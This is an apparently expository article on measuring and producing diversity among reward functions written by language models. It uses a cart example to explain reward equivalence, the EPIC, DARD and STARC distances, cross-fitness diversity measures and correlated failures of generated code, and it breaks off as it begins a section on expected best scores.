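# Diversity among reward functions written by language models: how it is measured and how it is produced

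## Reward functions written by language models, and why a batch should vary

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that gives a number after each action, and the software learns to act so that the total is as large as possible. This rule, the reward function, is usually a short piece of code, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly let language models write it. One model can write many reward functions for the same task. The designer then trains the software with each of them and keeps the one that gave the best result. Training with many reward functions is useful only if they differ in a way that matters, and their code can give a false impression of whether they do.

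### Rewards, policies and the task score

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, which might be a simulated robot hand or a cart on a track. At each time step, the agent's surroundings, called the environment, are in some state, such as a set of positions and speeds. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a next state (often with some randomness), and the reward function returns a number, the reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, so that the agent collects more reward.

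Most methods count a reward for less the later it comes. The agent maximises the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward one hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The designer usually has a measure of success separate from the reward function, called the task score, such as the share of attempts in which the hand turns the object the right way up. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished this measure from the reward and called it "fitness", as many papers still do. They showed that the best reward to learn from need not resemble fitness. In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step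 on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. All those that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties did well, with a peak around 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference of a few hundredths in the penalty could therefore separate a good reward function from a mediocre one.

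Finding a good reward function is therefore a search problem, the reward design problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

In the formula, $R$ is a reward function, $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure that trains a policy on $R$ in the environment $M$, and $F$ is the task score of that policy. $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average because training involves chance, so the same $R$ can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in another. $R$ affects the score only through the policy it produces, so elegant code doesn't raise the score by itself, and a designer normally has to train a policy to find out how good an $R$ is.

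People find this search hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered the results sub-optimal. *Eureka* instead gives a language model a description of the task in words and has it search for reward code $R$ that maximizes $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$.

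### How a language model comes to write different code from one prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different programs. A designer who wants repeatable output can fix the seed of the random draws, but even then, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes only a best effort to give the same response.

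The temperature $T$ controls how random the draws are. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If, partway through a reward function, the model gives 80% to a token that begins a distance term and 20% to one that begins a speed term, then $T = 1$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, $T = 2$ changes them to about 67% and 33%, and $T = 0.5$ changes them to about 94% and 6%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, according to the documentation page *Sampling parameters*. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unusual draw near the top of a function can change everything below it, but it can also change only a variable name.

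Users can no longer change the temperature on some leading models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 with any temperature other than the default returns an error, as it already did on Claude Opus 4.7. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and will reject it in future generations. Designers who use these models have to find another way to get varied reward functions.

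### The Eureka loop

Later systems mostly elaborate on Eureka, a procedure that Ma and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 that contains a sentence or so about the task ("To make the ant run forward as fast as possible") and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. To save space, a script cuts the code down to the part that defines what the agent observes, which is enough to identify the available variables by name.

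GPT-4 answers with a function that returns a total reward together with its parts. One Eureka reward for a hand that has to rotate an object ends in the line

`total_reward = 0.5 * rotation_reward + 0.3 * distance_reward - 0.2 * angular_velocity_penalty`

Each of the three terms is a reward component, and the coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 set how much each component counts. A candidate is a complete reward function that has not yet been chosen or rejected.

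Eureka draws a batch of $K = 16$ candidates independently from the same prompt. Ma and colleagues justify the batch size by the risk that code will fail to run. If a single candidate fails with probability $q$, all 16 fail with probability $q^{16}$, a probability that falls exponentially with batch size. In every environment they tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran. This argument requires the draws to be independent but not varied, so a model that wrote the same working program 16 times would satisfy it.

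Eureka then trains one policy on each working candidate with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and measures its task score. This step takes a lot of compute. Eureka selects the candidate with the highest score. During training it also records the task score and the value of every reward component at regular checkpoints. It sends GPT-4 these statistics, the selected code and advice on interpreting the statistics. The advice is to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero, rescale or replace a component whose values hardly change, and shrink a component that is much larger than the others. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates.

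The prompt keeps only the latest winner and its statistics, not the other 15 candidates, so from the second round on, the whole batch is based on one reward function. Any variety from the first batch that isn't in the winner is lost, unless the model follows the advice to start over.

Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per environment, each lasting five rounds. Each run produced 80 candidates, for up to 400 per environment, and took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. The procedure's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, and it did better than using the same budget on first attempts alone. Many of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones.

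The outline has changed little since then. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) fits 14 published methods into one loop with five stages: generate candidates, check them, train policies, evaluate the policies, and select what to build on. Some methods screen candidates before training, and some replace the task score with a model's assessment of images of the behaviour. The paper's main comparison used eight candidates per round over five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

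### What a designer gains from a varied batch

The choice of candidate can greatly affect the result, as one round of Eureka recorded in the same study shows. The model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the code check, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

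Nobody could have predicted those two figures from the code. If all eight candidates had been near-copies of the worst one, the designer would have learned little more from eight training runs than from one. A near-copy takes as much training as a new idea, and retrying a bad reward function is a poor use of a million steps. It is not quite worthless, because training is noisy and a second run on the same reward may turn out differently. For the same reason, the gap between 89% and zero is probably due in part to luck, since each figure comes from a single run.

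Variety has limits as a goal. Sixteen candidates that are each wrong in their own way are very diverse and of no use to anyone. The designer wants candidates that spread over several plausible designs, so that at least one of them suits the task and the learning algorithm. There are four common ways to widen a batch:

- The designer can raise the temperature, as *R^2E* (2026) recommends in order to keep the model from settling too early on conventional code.
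- The designer can vary the prompt, by rewording it or by giving the model a role such as that of a cautious safety engineer, and *RHyVE* (2026) combined several prompt variants with several temperatures and repeated draws.
- The designer can use several source models, meaning that different language models write different candidates, in the hope that their habits differ.
- The designer can have a model edit an earlier candidate (mutation) or combine parts of two or more (crossover), the latter with a prompt like the one in *RF-Agent* (2026) that calls for joining successful components, while *EvoNav* (2026) adds fresh random candidates to keep the population from narrowing.

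All four act on the text the language model writes. Varying the text does not guarantee that the trained policies will also differ, as a very small example shows.

### Four candidates for one cart

A cart stands on a straight track and has to get to a goal. It can move at most one cell per step. Let $d$ be its distance from the goal in cells and $v$ its speed, with a sign for the direction; a prime marks the value in the next state, after the move. A language model has written four candidates:

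```python
# A
def reward(d, v, d_next, v_next):
    return -d_next

# B
def compute_reward(gap, speed, new_gap, new_speed):
    base = 5
    weight = 2
    return base - weight * new_gap

# C
def reward(d, v, d_next, v_next):
    return d - d_next

# D
def reward(d, v, d_next, v_next):
    return -d_next + abs(v_next)
```

In symbols, $A = -d'$, $B = 5 - 2d'$, $C = d - d'$ and $D = -d' + |v'|$. A penalizes the cart for each cell between it and the goal. B doubles that penalty, adds a constant and uses different variable names. C rewards the cart for reducing its distance to the goal. D is A plus a bonus for speed in either direction.

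The four functions return these rewards for a few single steps, if the speed is one cell per step when the cart moves and zero when it stands still:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal, from 4 cells away to 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Standing still 4 cells away | −4 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| Away from the goal, from 3 cells to 4 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Standing still at the goal | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

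No two columns agree, but some of the candidates may not be really different. A program that compares text would rate A and B as far apart, because they share hardly any names, and A and C as nearly the same, because they differ by one variable. Comparing the numbers suggests a different grouping. B always equals five plus twice A, while C gives zero both for waiting at the goal and for waiting four cells short of it. D differs from A only when the cart is moving, and it is not obvious whether a bonus of one per step is enough to change what the cart learns to do. A designer who can afford only two training runs could not tell from the code and the table which two candidates to pick.

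Reward functions can be compared by their code, by the rewards they assign, or by the policies they produce after training. A code measure compares the text or structure of candidates without running them. It takes little compute, but it counts renamed variables as a difference unless such changes are removed first. A behavioural measure compares either the rewards that candidates assign to the same steps, as in the table, or the trained policies. Comparing policies requires at least one training run per candidate, and usually more because the results are noisy.

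Reward functions can be compared by their code, their reward values or the behaviour that results from training, and two that match in one respect may differ in another. Ma and colleagues point out that programs with different syntax may be functionally identical, and that the same reward can perform very differently when the settings of the learning algorithm change.

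## Theory: when two reward functions ask for the same behaviour

The designer can answer part of the question exactly with a few lines of algebra and no training run. If the cart's episodes never end, A, B and C rank all policies in the same order, so they share a best policy, while D has a different one. Researchers use distances based on the same algebra to compare reward functions that are neither quite equivalent nor plainly different.

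### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average discounted sum of rewards that a policy $\pi$ collects under the reward function $R$. Two reward functions are equivalent in an environment if ranking all policies by $J$ gives the same order under both. This is stricter than requiring the same best policy, since two functions can share a best policy and still order the rest differently. The difference matters in practice because training often fails to reach the best policy.

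Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every $J$ by that number, so the order stays the same. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps most of the terms cancel:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\right] = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

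If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Their theorem also has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. When the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or its existing rewards, the only other changes to each step's reward that are sure to preserve the best policies are rescaling and adding a constant.

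Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change the optimal behaviour if all episodes have the same length or none ends, because every policy then collects the constant equally often. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that for $\gamma$ below 1, adding the constant is a case of shaping, with the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state.

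When the environment is known, a designer can also move reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing how policies rank, provided the action's average reward stays the same, because only that average counts. The designer can also assign any reward to steps that cannot happen. For example, the cart cannot jump four cells at once, so a candidate with a line that returns −1,000 for such a jump is equivalent to the same candidate without that line. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this change redistribution. They build on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies alike in an environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

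### The verdict on the four candidates

Suppose that the cart's episodes never end and that $\gamma$ is below 1. B equals $5 + 2A$, so it differs from A only by a positive factor and a constant, and the two are equivalent. C needs one identity:

$$d - d' = (d - \gamma d') - (1-\gamma)d'$$

The term in brackets is shaping with the potential $\Phi = -d$. The remaining term is the positive number $1-\gamma$ times $A$, where $A = -d'$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, C is therefore $0.01A$ plus shaping, which makes it equivalent to A.

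Two policies can be used to check the arithmetic. A cart that starts four cells from the goal, drives straight there and stays collects about −5.96 under A and about 3.94 under C. A cart that never moves collects −400 under A and 0 under C. Driving to the goal scores higher under both functions, by 394.04 under A and by a hundredth of that, 3.94, under C.

The condition on $\gamma$ matters because at $\gamma = 1$ the factor $1-\gamma$ vanishes and C consists only of shaping. Its total is then the starting distance minus the final distance, so a cart that wanders for an hour before reaching the goal earns the same total as one that drives straight there.

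D, by contrast, reverses how A ranks two policies, staying at the goal and moving back and forth between the goal and the next cell. Under D, the step out earns $-1 + 1 = 0$ and the step back earns $0 + 1 = 1$, so moving back and forth averages 0.5 per step, while staying at the goal earns 0. Under A, moving back and forth averages −0.5 and staying again earns 0. A perfect learner with D would therefore reach the goal but never stop there.

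With a speed bonus of $k|v'|$, the shuttling cart averages $k - 0.5$, so it beats the parked cart only when $k$ is above about one half. A version of D with a coefficient of 0.4 therefore has the same best policy as A, although its code is almost the same as D's. It is still not equivalent to A, because the two rank some policies differently. Under A, waiting one cell short of the goal scores the same on average as sweeping back and forth between the goal and the cell two away, because the mean distance is one cell in both cases. With the speed bonus, the sweep scores higher.

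A small edit to C has a similar effect. The function `max(0, d - d_next)` gives 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away, so shuttling back and forth again earns an average of 0.5 per step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this form on a simulated agent that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid with a line of wall or lava in its way. The agent also received up to 1 for reaching the goal. It learned the task in none of 20 runs. Instead, it went round in loops and collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses in each episode that ran out of time. With the same distances in potential form, it collected only 2.05 to 2.50 in a timed-out episode.

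Nothing in particular leads language models to write potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards omit the discount factor that potential-based shaping requires and may penalise standing still, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Exact equivalence, as between A, B and C, is probably uncommon among real candidates with several components each.

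### If the episode ends at the goal

Many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, and A and B are then no longer equivalent, even though their code is unchanged. B gives 3 for each step the cart spends one cell from the goal, and 5 once for entering. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cart that waits next to the goal forever collects 300. Waiting just one step before entering gives $3 + 0.99 \times 5 = 7.95$, which is also more than the 5 for entering immediately. The best policy under B is therefore to approach the goal and never enter it. Under A, every step outside the goal gives a reward of −1 or less, so the best policy is still to drive straight in.

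*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates the general rule that the potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends. B's constant of 5 corresponds to a potential of −500 in every state, including the goal, so it breaks the rule. C's potential is $-d$, which is zero at the goal, so C remains equivalent to A. The line of code that decides such a case is the rule for ending an episode, which is part of the environment, so whoever writes a candidate may never see it.

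A time limit does less harm to shaping. It leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in the total, but $\gamma^T$ is only about 0.04 at the 324-step limit that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used.

### Distances that need no training

A yes-or-no test labels a near-copy of A as different from A, the same label it gives a reward for driving off the end of the track. To measure how much two reward functions differ, a designer can compute both on the same set of steps and correlate the results. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) did this with racing rewards written by a language model, and *Text-to-Drive* (2024) used a rank correlation for driving rewards.

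Plain correlation fails to identify the equivalent reward functions in the cart example. If the test steps are spread evenly over starting distances of one to ten cells, and over moving towards the goal, moving away from it and staying put, the correlation is 0.27 between A and C, which are equivalent, and 0.99 between A and D, which are not. Shaping hides the similarity between A and C, while the large differences in distance in D mask its small speed bonus.

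The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents three distances for this purpose, EPIC, DARD and STARC. Each first canonicalises the reward functions, rewriting them in a standard form that removes differences due to shaping. It then normalises them to a common scale and measures the remaining difference.

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the method of Gleave and colleagues. Its standard form is

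$$\bar R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',U,X') - R(s,U,X') - \gamma R(X,U,X')\right]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are random states and $U$ is a random action, all drawn independently. The formula works because a potential leaves a trace in averages. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers the reward for leaving $s$, but it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by just as much, and the formula subtracts that average. If $m$ is the average distance and $w$ the average absolute speed over the random states, the four candidates become:

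- A: $m - d'$
- B: $2(m - d')$
- C: $(1-\gamma)(m - d')$
- D: $(m - d') + (|v'| - w)$

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between two standard forms over a set of test steps and converts it into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Correlation does not depend on scale, so no separate normalisation is needed. A, B and C are at distance 0 from one another, as they should be. D is at distance 0.08 from them on the test steps described above, but the distance rises to 0.26 if all the test steps begin one cell from the goal, even though the reward functions have not changed.

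Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, "Mirage", to show how badly the choice of test steps can distort the measured distance between rewards. Mirage matched the true reward of a maze task everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on test steps from an agent that moved at random and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, because neither agent went near the spot often enough. On a mixture of both kinds of step, the distance rose to 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage performed much worse, with an average return of −30.4 against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend using test steps that broadly cover the plausible ones.

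EPIC also needs rewards for jumps that no agent could make, because it draws $X'$ independently of the current state. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random states with states that a model of the environment predicts. The result is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. For the cart, A's standard form then compares the distance from the goal after the move with the average over the available moves. It is 1 for a step towards the goal, 0 for standing still and −1 for a step away. D's values for the same moves are 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3. If the three moves are equally common, the DARD distance between A and D is 0.26 wherever outside the goal the test steps begin, so it reflects the speed bonus even on a long track.

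Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the difference between EPIC and DARD with a reward function that was equivalent to the true one on possible steps and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one fitted to reward values, although the policy trained on the first had a return of 32.8 and the policy trained on the second had 82.3. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. However, DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, as with a negative distance to the goal and very short time steps, because small errors in the reward then dominate. Reward code should suffer less from this than a learned reward because it returns exact values, though an inexact model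 of the environment can reintroduce errors.

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. A member that is easy to compute uses the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the discounted sum that some fixed policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$. The standard form is the average of

$$R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$$

over the next states to which the action can lead. Any fixed policy will do, even one that never moves. With that policy and $\gamma = 0.99$, A becomes $100(d-d')$, B becomes $200(d-d')$, C stays $d-d'$ and D becomes $100(d-d') + |v'|$. Dividing each by its overall size makes A, B and C identical and leaves D about one part in a hundred away.

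| Distance | Differences it ignores | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | Scale, constants | Rewards on shared test steps |
| EPIC | Scale, constants, shaping | Rewards for arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible steps |
| DARD | Scale, constants, shaping | A model of the environment |
| STARC | Scale, constants, shaping, redistribution | The value function of a fixed policy, and samples from the environment |

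### What a small distance guarantees

The usual test of such a distance is regret, the reward that a designer loses under one reward function by using a policy suited to another. Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss under $R_1$ from using the best policy for $R_2$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Here $\|R_1\|_2$ is the overall size of $R_1$. $K$ is large when the two best policies often take steps that are rare among the test steps, and no finite $K$ exists if they take steps that the test set leaves out. The cart's test steps all begin outside the goal, so they give no guarantee for a policy that rests in the goal. $K$ is never below 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor multiplying the distance is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, and the bound is useful only when the distance is tiny.

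Skalse and colleagues object that this bound has the wrong yardstick. A reward function can contain huge numbers and still make little difference between one policy and another, and a loss that looks small beside the numbers may then be most of what there was to gain. They ask for a bound relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

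The bound should hold for some fixed number $U$ whenever $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$. Every STARC distance provably satisfies it, and EPIC provably does not. Every STARC distance also gives a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies produces a large loss. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies the same way. DARD's lower bound fails in some environments because impossible steps still affect one of its terms. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove an upper bound for it. The STARC proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

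These results concern the worst loss over all policies, which explains why D is so close to A. Suppose the track ends eleven cells from the goal and the cart starts at that end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns of the best and worst policies under A differ by about 1,047, and a cart that drives to the goal and then shuttles loses about 45 of that, or 4%. D and A are nearly the same along the track but differ at the last cell. D still fails every time if the designer's task score counts only carts that come to rest at the goal. A small distance therefore does not show that one of two candidates is redundant, unless the task score also tolerates small losses.

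In practice, designers have to estimate the distances from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, they estimated the distance between a reward and its own shaped version at 0.90, when the true value is 0. They estimated the distance between the reward and its opposite at 1.71. The estimates put the two rewards in the right order, but a distance of 0.90 alone would not show that the shaped version was equivalent to the original.

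Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested EPIC on samples with missing steps. They generated shaped versions of a constant reward in an environment with eight states. When the sample included every step, EPIC gave all the versions the same standard form. When about a third of the steps were missing, one entry of the standard form varied with a standard deviation of 2.84, which rose to 7.36 when 77% were missing. They propose a different distance that relies more on the steps present in the sample. Missing steps are less of a problem for candidates written as code than for rewards known only from recorded data, because a designer can run the code on any pair of states. The exception is code that reads quantities, such as contact forces, that only a simulator can supply.

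### Measures on trained policies

The distances above concern what reward functions favour in principle. A designer who has already trained the policies can compare what they do.

One way to compare policies is to count how much time each spends in each state. Skalse and colleagues note that if the counts also include actions and next states and discount later steps, a policy's total reward is the sum of each count times its corresponding reward. Policies with the same counts therefore earn the same total under every reward function. In the long run, the parked cart spends all its time at the goal, and the shuttling cart spends half its time there and half one cell away. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Text-to-Drive* applied to driving trajectories, is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. For the two carts it is 0.31 bits. It would be the same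 if the shuttling cart spent the other half of its time fifty cells away, because the measure does not depend on how far apart the states are.

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises an attempt, and two policies count as different if their numbers differ enough. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) used the position of the gripper when it first touched the mug as the descriptor for a mug-grasping task. It also had a language model propose descriptors, by asking separately what to measure and when. The choice of descriptor determines which policies count as different. The final distance from the goal hardly separates the parked cart from the shuttling one, since it is 0 for the first and 0 or 1 for the second, but the average speed separates them completely.

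The cross-fitness matrix avoids the need for a hand-picked descriptor. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, used it to guide an evolutionary search for varied reward functions. They train one policy on each reward function in a population and then score every policy under every reward. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the total, undiscounted reward that policy $i$ collects under reward $j$, averaged over several attempts. For carts that start four cells from the goal and run for 99 steps, with perfect training, the matrix has only two different rows:

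| Policy | Under A | Under B | Under C | Under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, B or C: drives to the goal and parks | −6 | 483 | 4 | −2 |
| Trained on D: drives to the goal and shuttles | −54 | 387 | 3 | 45 |

The columns have very different scales, so Bolouri and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Each row of the rescaled matrix is one policy's profile. The policies trained on A, B and C all have the profile (1, 1, 1, 0), and the policy trained on D has (0, 0, 0, 1).

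Behavioral Diversity is the average cosine distance between the profiles $f_i$ of $N$ policies, over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{BD} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}\right)$$

The cosine distance is 0 between any two of the first three policies and 1 between each of them and the fourth. Three of the six pairs are therefore at distance 1, and the Behavioral Diversity of the batch is 0.5.

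Without discounting, C's total depends only on where the cart is when the episode ends, so a single extra step can change column C. If the episode lasted 100 steps instead of 99, the shuttling cart would end at the goal, both policies would score 4, and the rescaled column would be all zeros. The Behavioral Diversity would still be 0.5, because the other columns separate the two kinds of policy.

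Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of kinds. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs, here one minus the cosine distance, divides the table by the number of items and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For the four policies, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75. If two policies had parked and two had shuttled, the score would be exactly 2.

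The Vendi score is easier to interpret for larger batches. If 16 candidates form four groups of four, with identical behaviour within each group and unrelated behaviour across groups, the Behavioral Diversity is 0.8 and the Vendi score is 4. If all 16 are unrelated, the Behavioral Diversity is 1 and the Vendi score is 16. There are four times as many kinds of behaviour in the second case, but the average distance is only 0.2 higher.

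Both figures depend on which reward functions are in the population. Adding another copy of A to the four candidates lowers the Behavioral Diversity to 0.4, and adding another copy of D raises it to 0.6, while the number of kinds stays at two. A profile also records only differences that affect at least one reward in the population. If no candidate depends on smoothness, a jerky policy and a smooth one can have the same profile. If all the policies are nearly the same, rescaling stretches the chance differences between them to fill the range from 0 to 1. Bolouri and colleagues caution that each method they compared produced its own population of reward functions, so the diversity figures describe variety within each population and are not on a common scale.

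### Equivalent rewards that train differently

Equivalent reward functions rank finished policies the same way, but they can differ in how easily a learning algorithm finds a good policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task compared three reward functions that are equivalent apart from the small effect of the time limit. The first rewarded agents only for reaching the goal. The other two added shaping to that reward, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten policies on each and measured the area under the curve of success during training, which runs from 0 to 1. With the wider of two fields of view, the averages were 0.56 for the plain reward, 0.45 with straight-line shaping and 0.84 with shortest-path shaping.

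An older result by Wiewiora helps to explain this: for some learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting the learner with that potential as its estimate of how good each state is. A potential based on the shortest path gives a useful first estimate, but one based on a straight line can lead the agent into the lava. Shaping also gave an immediate reward for stepping into the lava. The potential was zero where an episode ended and negative everywhere else, so halfway along the route a step into the lava earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. These amounts cancel over a whole episode, but an untrained agent has not learned that yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes with straight-line shaping ended in the lava, against 23% with the plain reward.

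By the same reasoning, C may well train faster than A, because its shaping part works as a sensible first guess about the track. A designer who keeps only the best policy can therefore benefit from having both reward functions in the batch, although this would not help if the learner were perfect.

Training can also produce different policies by chance from rewards that the theory treats as equivalent. In a task with a wall and a narrow field of view, the ten runs with shortest-path shaping differed only in their random seed. Seven learned the task, and the other three ran out of time in almost every training episode and never learned it. At those rates, if a designer trained one policy on each of two identical copies of the reward, one would succeed and the other fail 42% of the time, and any measure based on trained policies would then count the two copies as different.

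Several runs per candidate make that mistake less likely but require more training. Three seeds for each of 16 candidates means 48 training runs, and a cross-fitness matrix with one policy per candidate then needs 256 evaluations. Gleave and colleagues took 17 seconds to compute a rough version of EPIC for a set of rewards on a line. Nyanhongo and colleagues accordingly suggest direct comparison as a first screen before training. A designer who discarded duplicates this way would train only one of A and B, but would also discard C, which might have been the one that trained successfully.

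## Theory: what variety adds when only the best candidate is kept

A designer who keeps only the best candidate in a batch needs just one to be good, even if the rest are bad. The useful quantity is therefore how far the best score is likely to exceed the average. Probability theory gives a fairly simple formula for this, which depends on how much the candidates' scores vary independently of one another.

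### The chance that at least one candidate runs

The lowest bar for a candidate is that its code runs. If each candidate runs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $K = 16$ this is 99.998%. Ma and colleagues used this reasoning to justify drawing a batch.

Now suppose that the prompt describes the interface badly, that is, the variables a reward function may read and what they mean. With probability $s$ the model misreads it in a way that breaks every candidate in the batch. Otherwise each candidate runs with probability $p'$. The chance that nothing runs is then

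$$s + (1-s)(1-p')^K$$

which never falls below $s$, however large the batch. With $s = 0.1$ and $p' = 0.556$, half of all candidates still run on average, but a batch of 16 fails completely one time in ten instead of one time in 65,536. The failure rate of single candidates is the same in both cases, so it gives no warning. A milder misreading that breaks 90% of candidates sets no strict floor, but all 16 would still fail 19% of the time.

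Reward code fails in ways that suggest a common cause. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) compared four methods and traced many errors to undefined variables and to code that ignored the required template. In the method with the lowest error rate, the model only sets coefficients for ready-made functions, which also leaves less room for variety. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues found candidates that confused the numbers standing for actions or read fields that did not exist. When they specified the whole interface in the prompt, no accepted candidate contained such an error. The prompt had caused the errors, so drawing more candidates from it would have been a poor fix.

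Eureka's first batches always contained a working program, so $s$ was probably small there. But code that runs can still be wrong, and programs other than reward functions often fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write a missile-interception program in three programming languages, then ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

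*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in contest problems. Majority voting among programs from the same model achieved less than 0.3 of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. These figures don't carry over directly to reward design, because a vote needs most programs to be right and a designer needs only one good candidate. But they do give reason to doubt independence as a default assumption.

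### The expected best score

The same idea works for scores. Let candidate $i$ have the true score $S_i$, meaning the average task score of the policies that training on it would produce, and write

$$S_i = \mu + A + B_i$$

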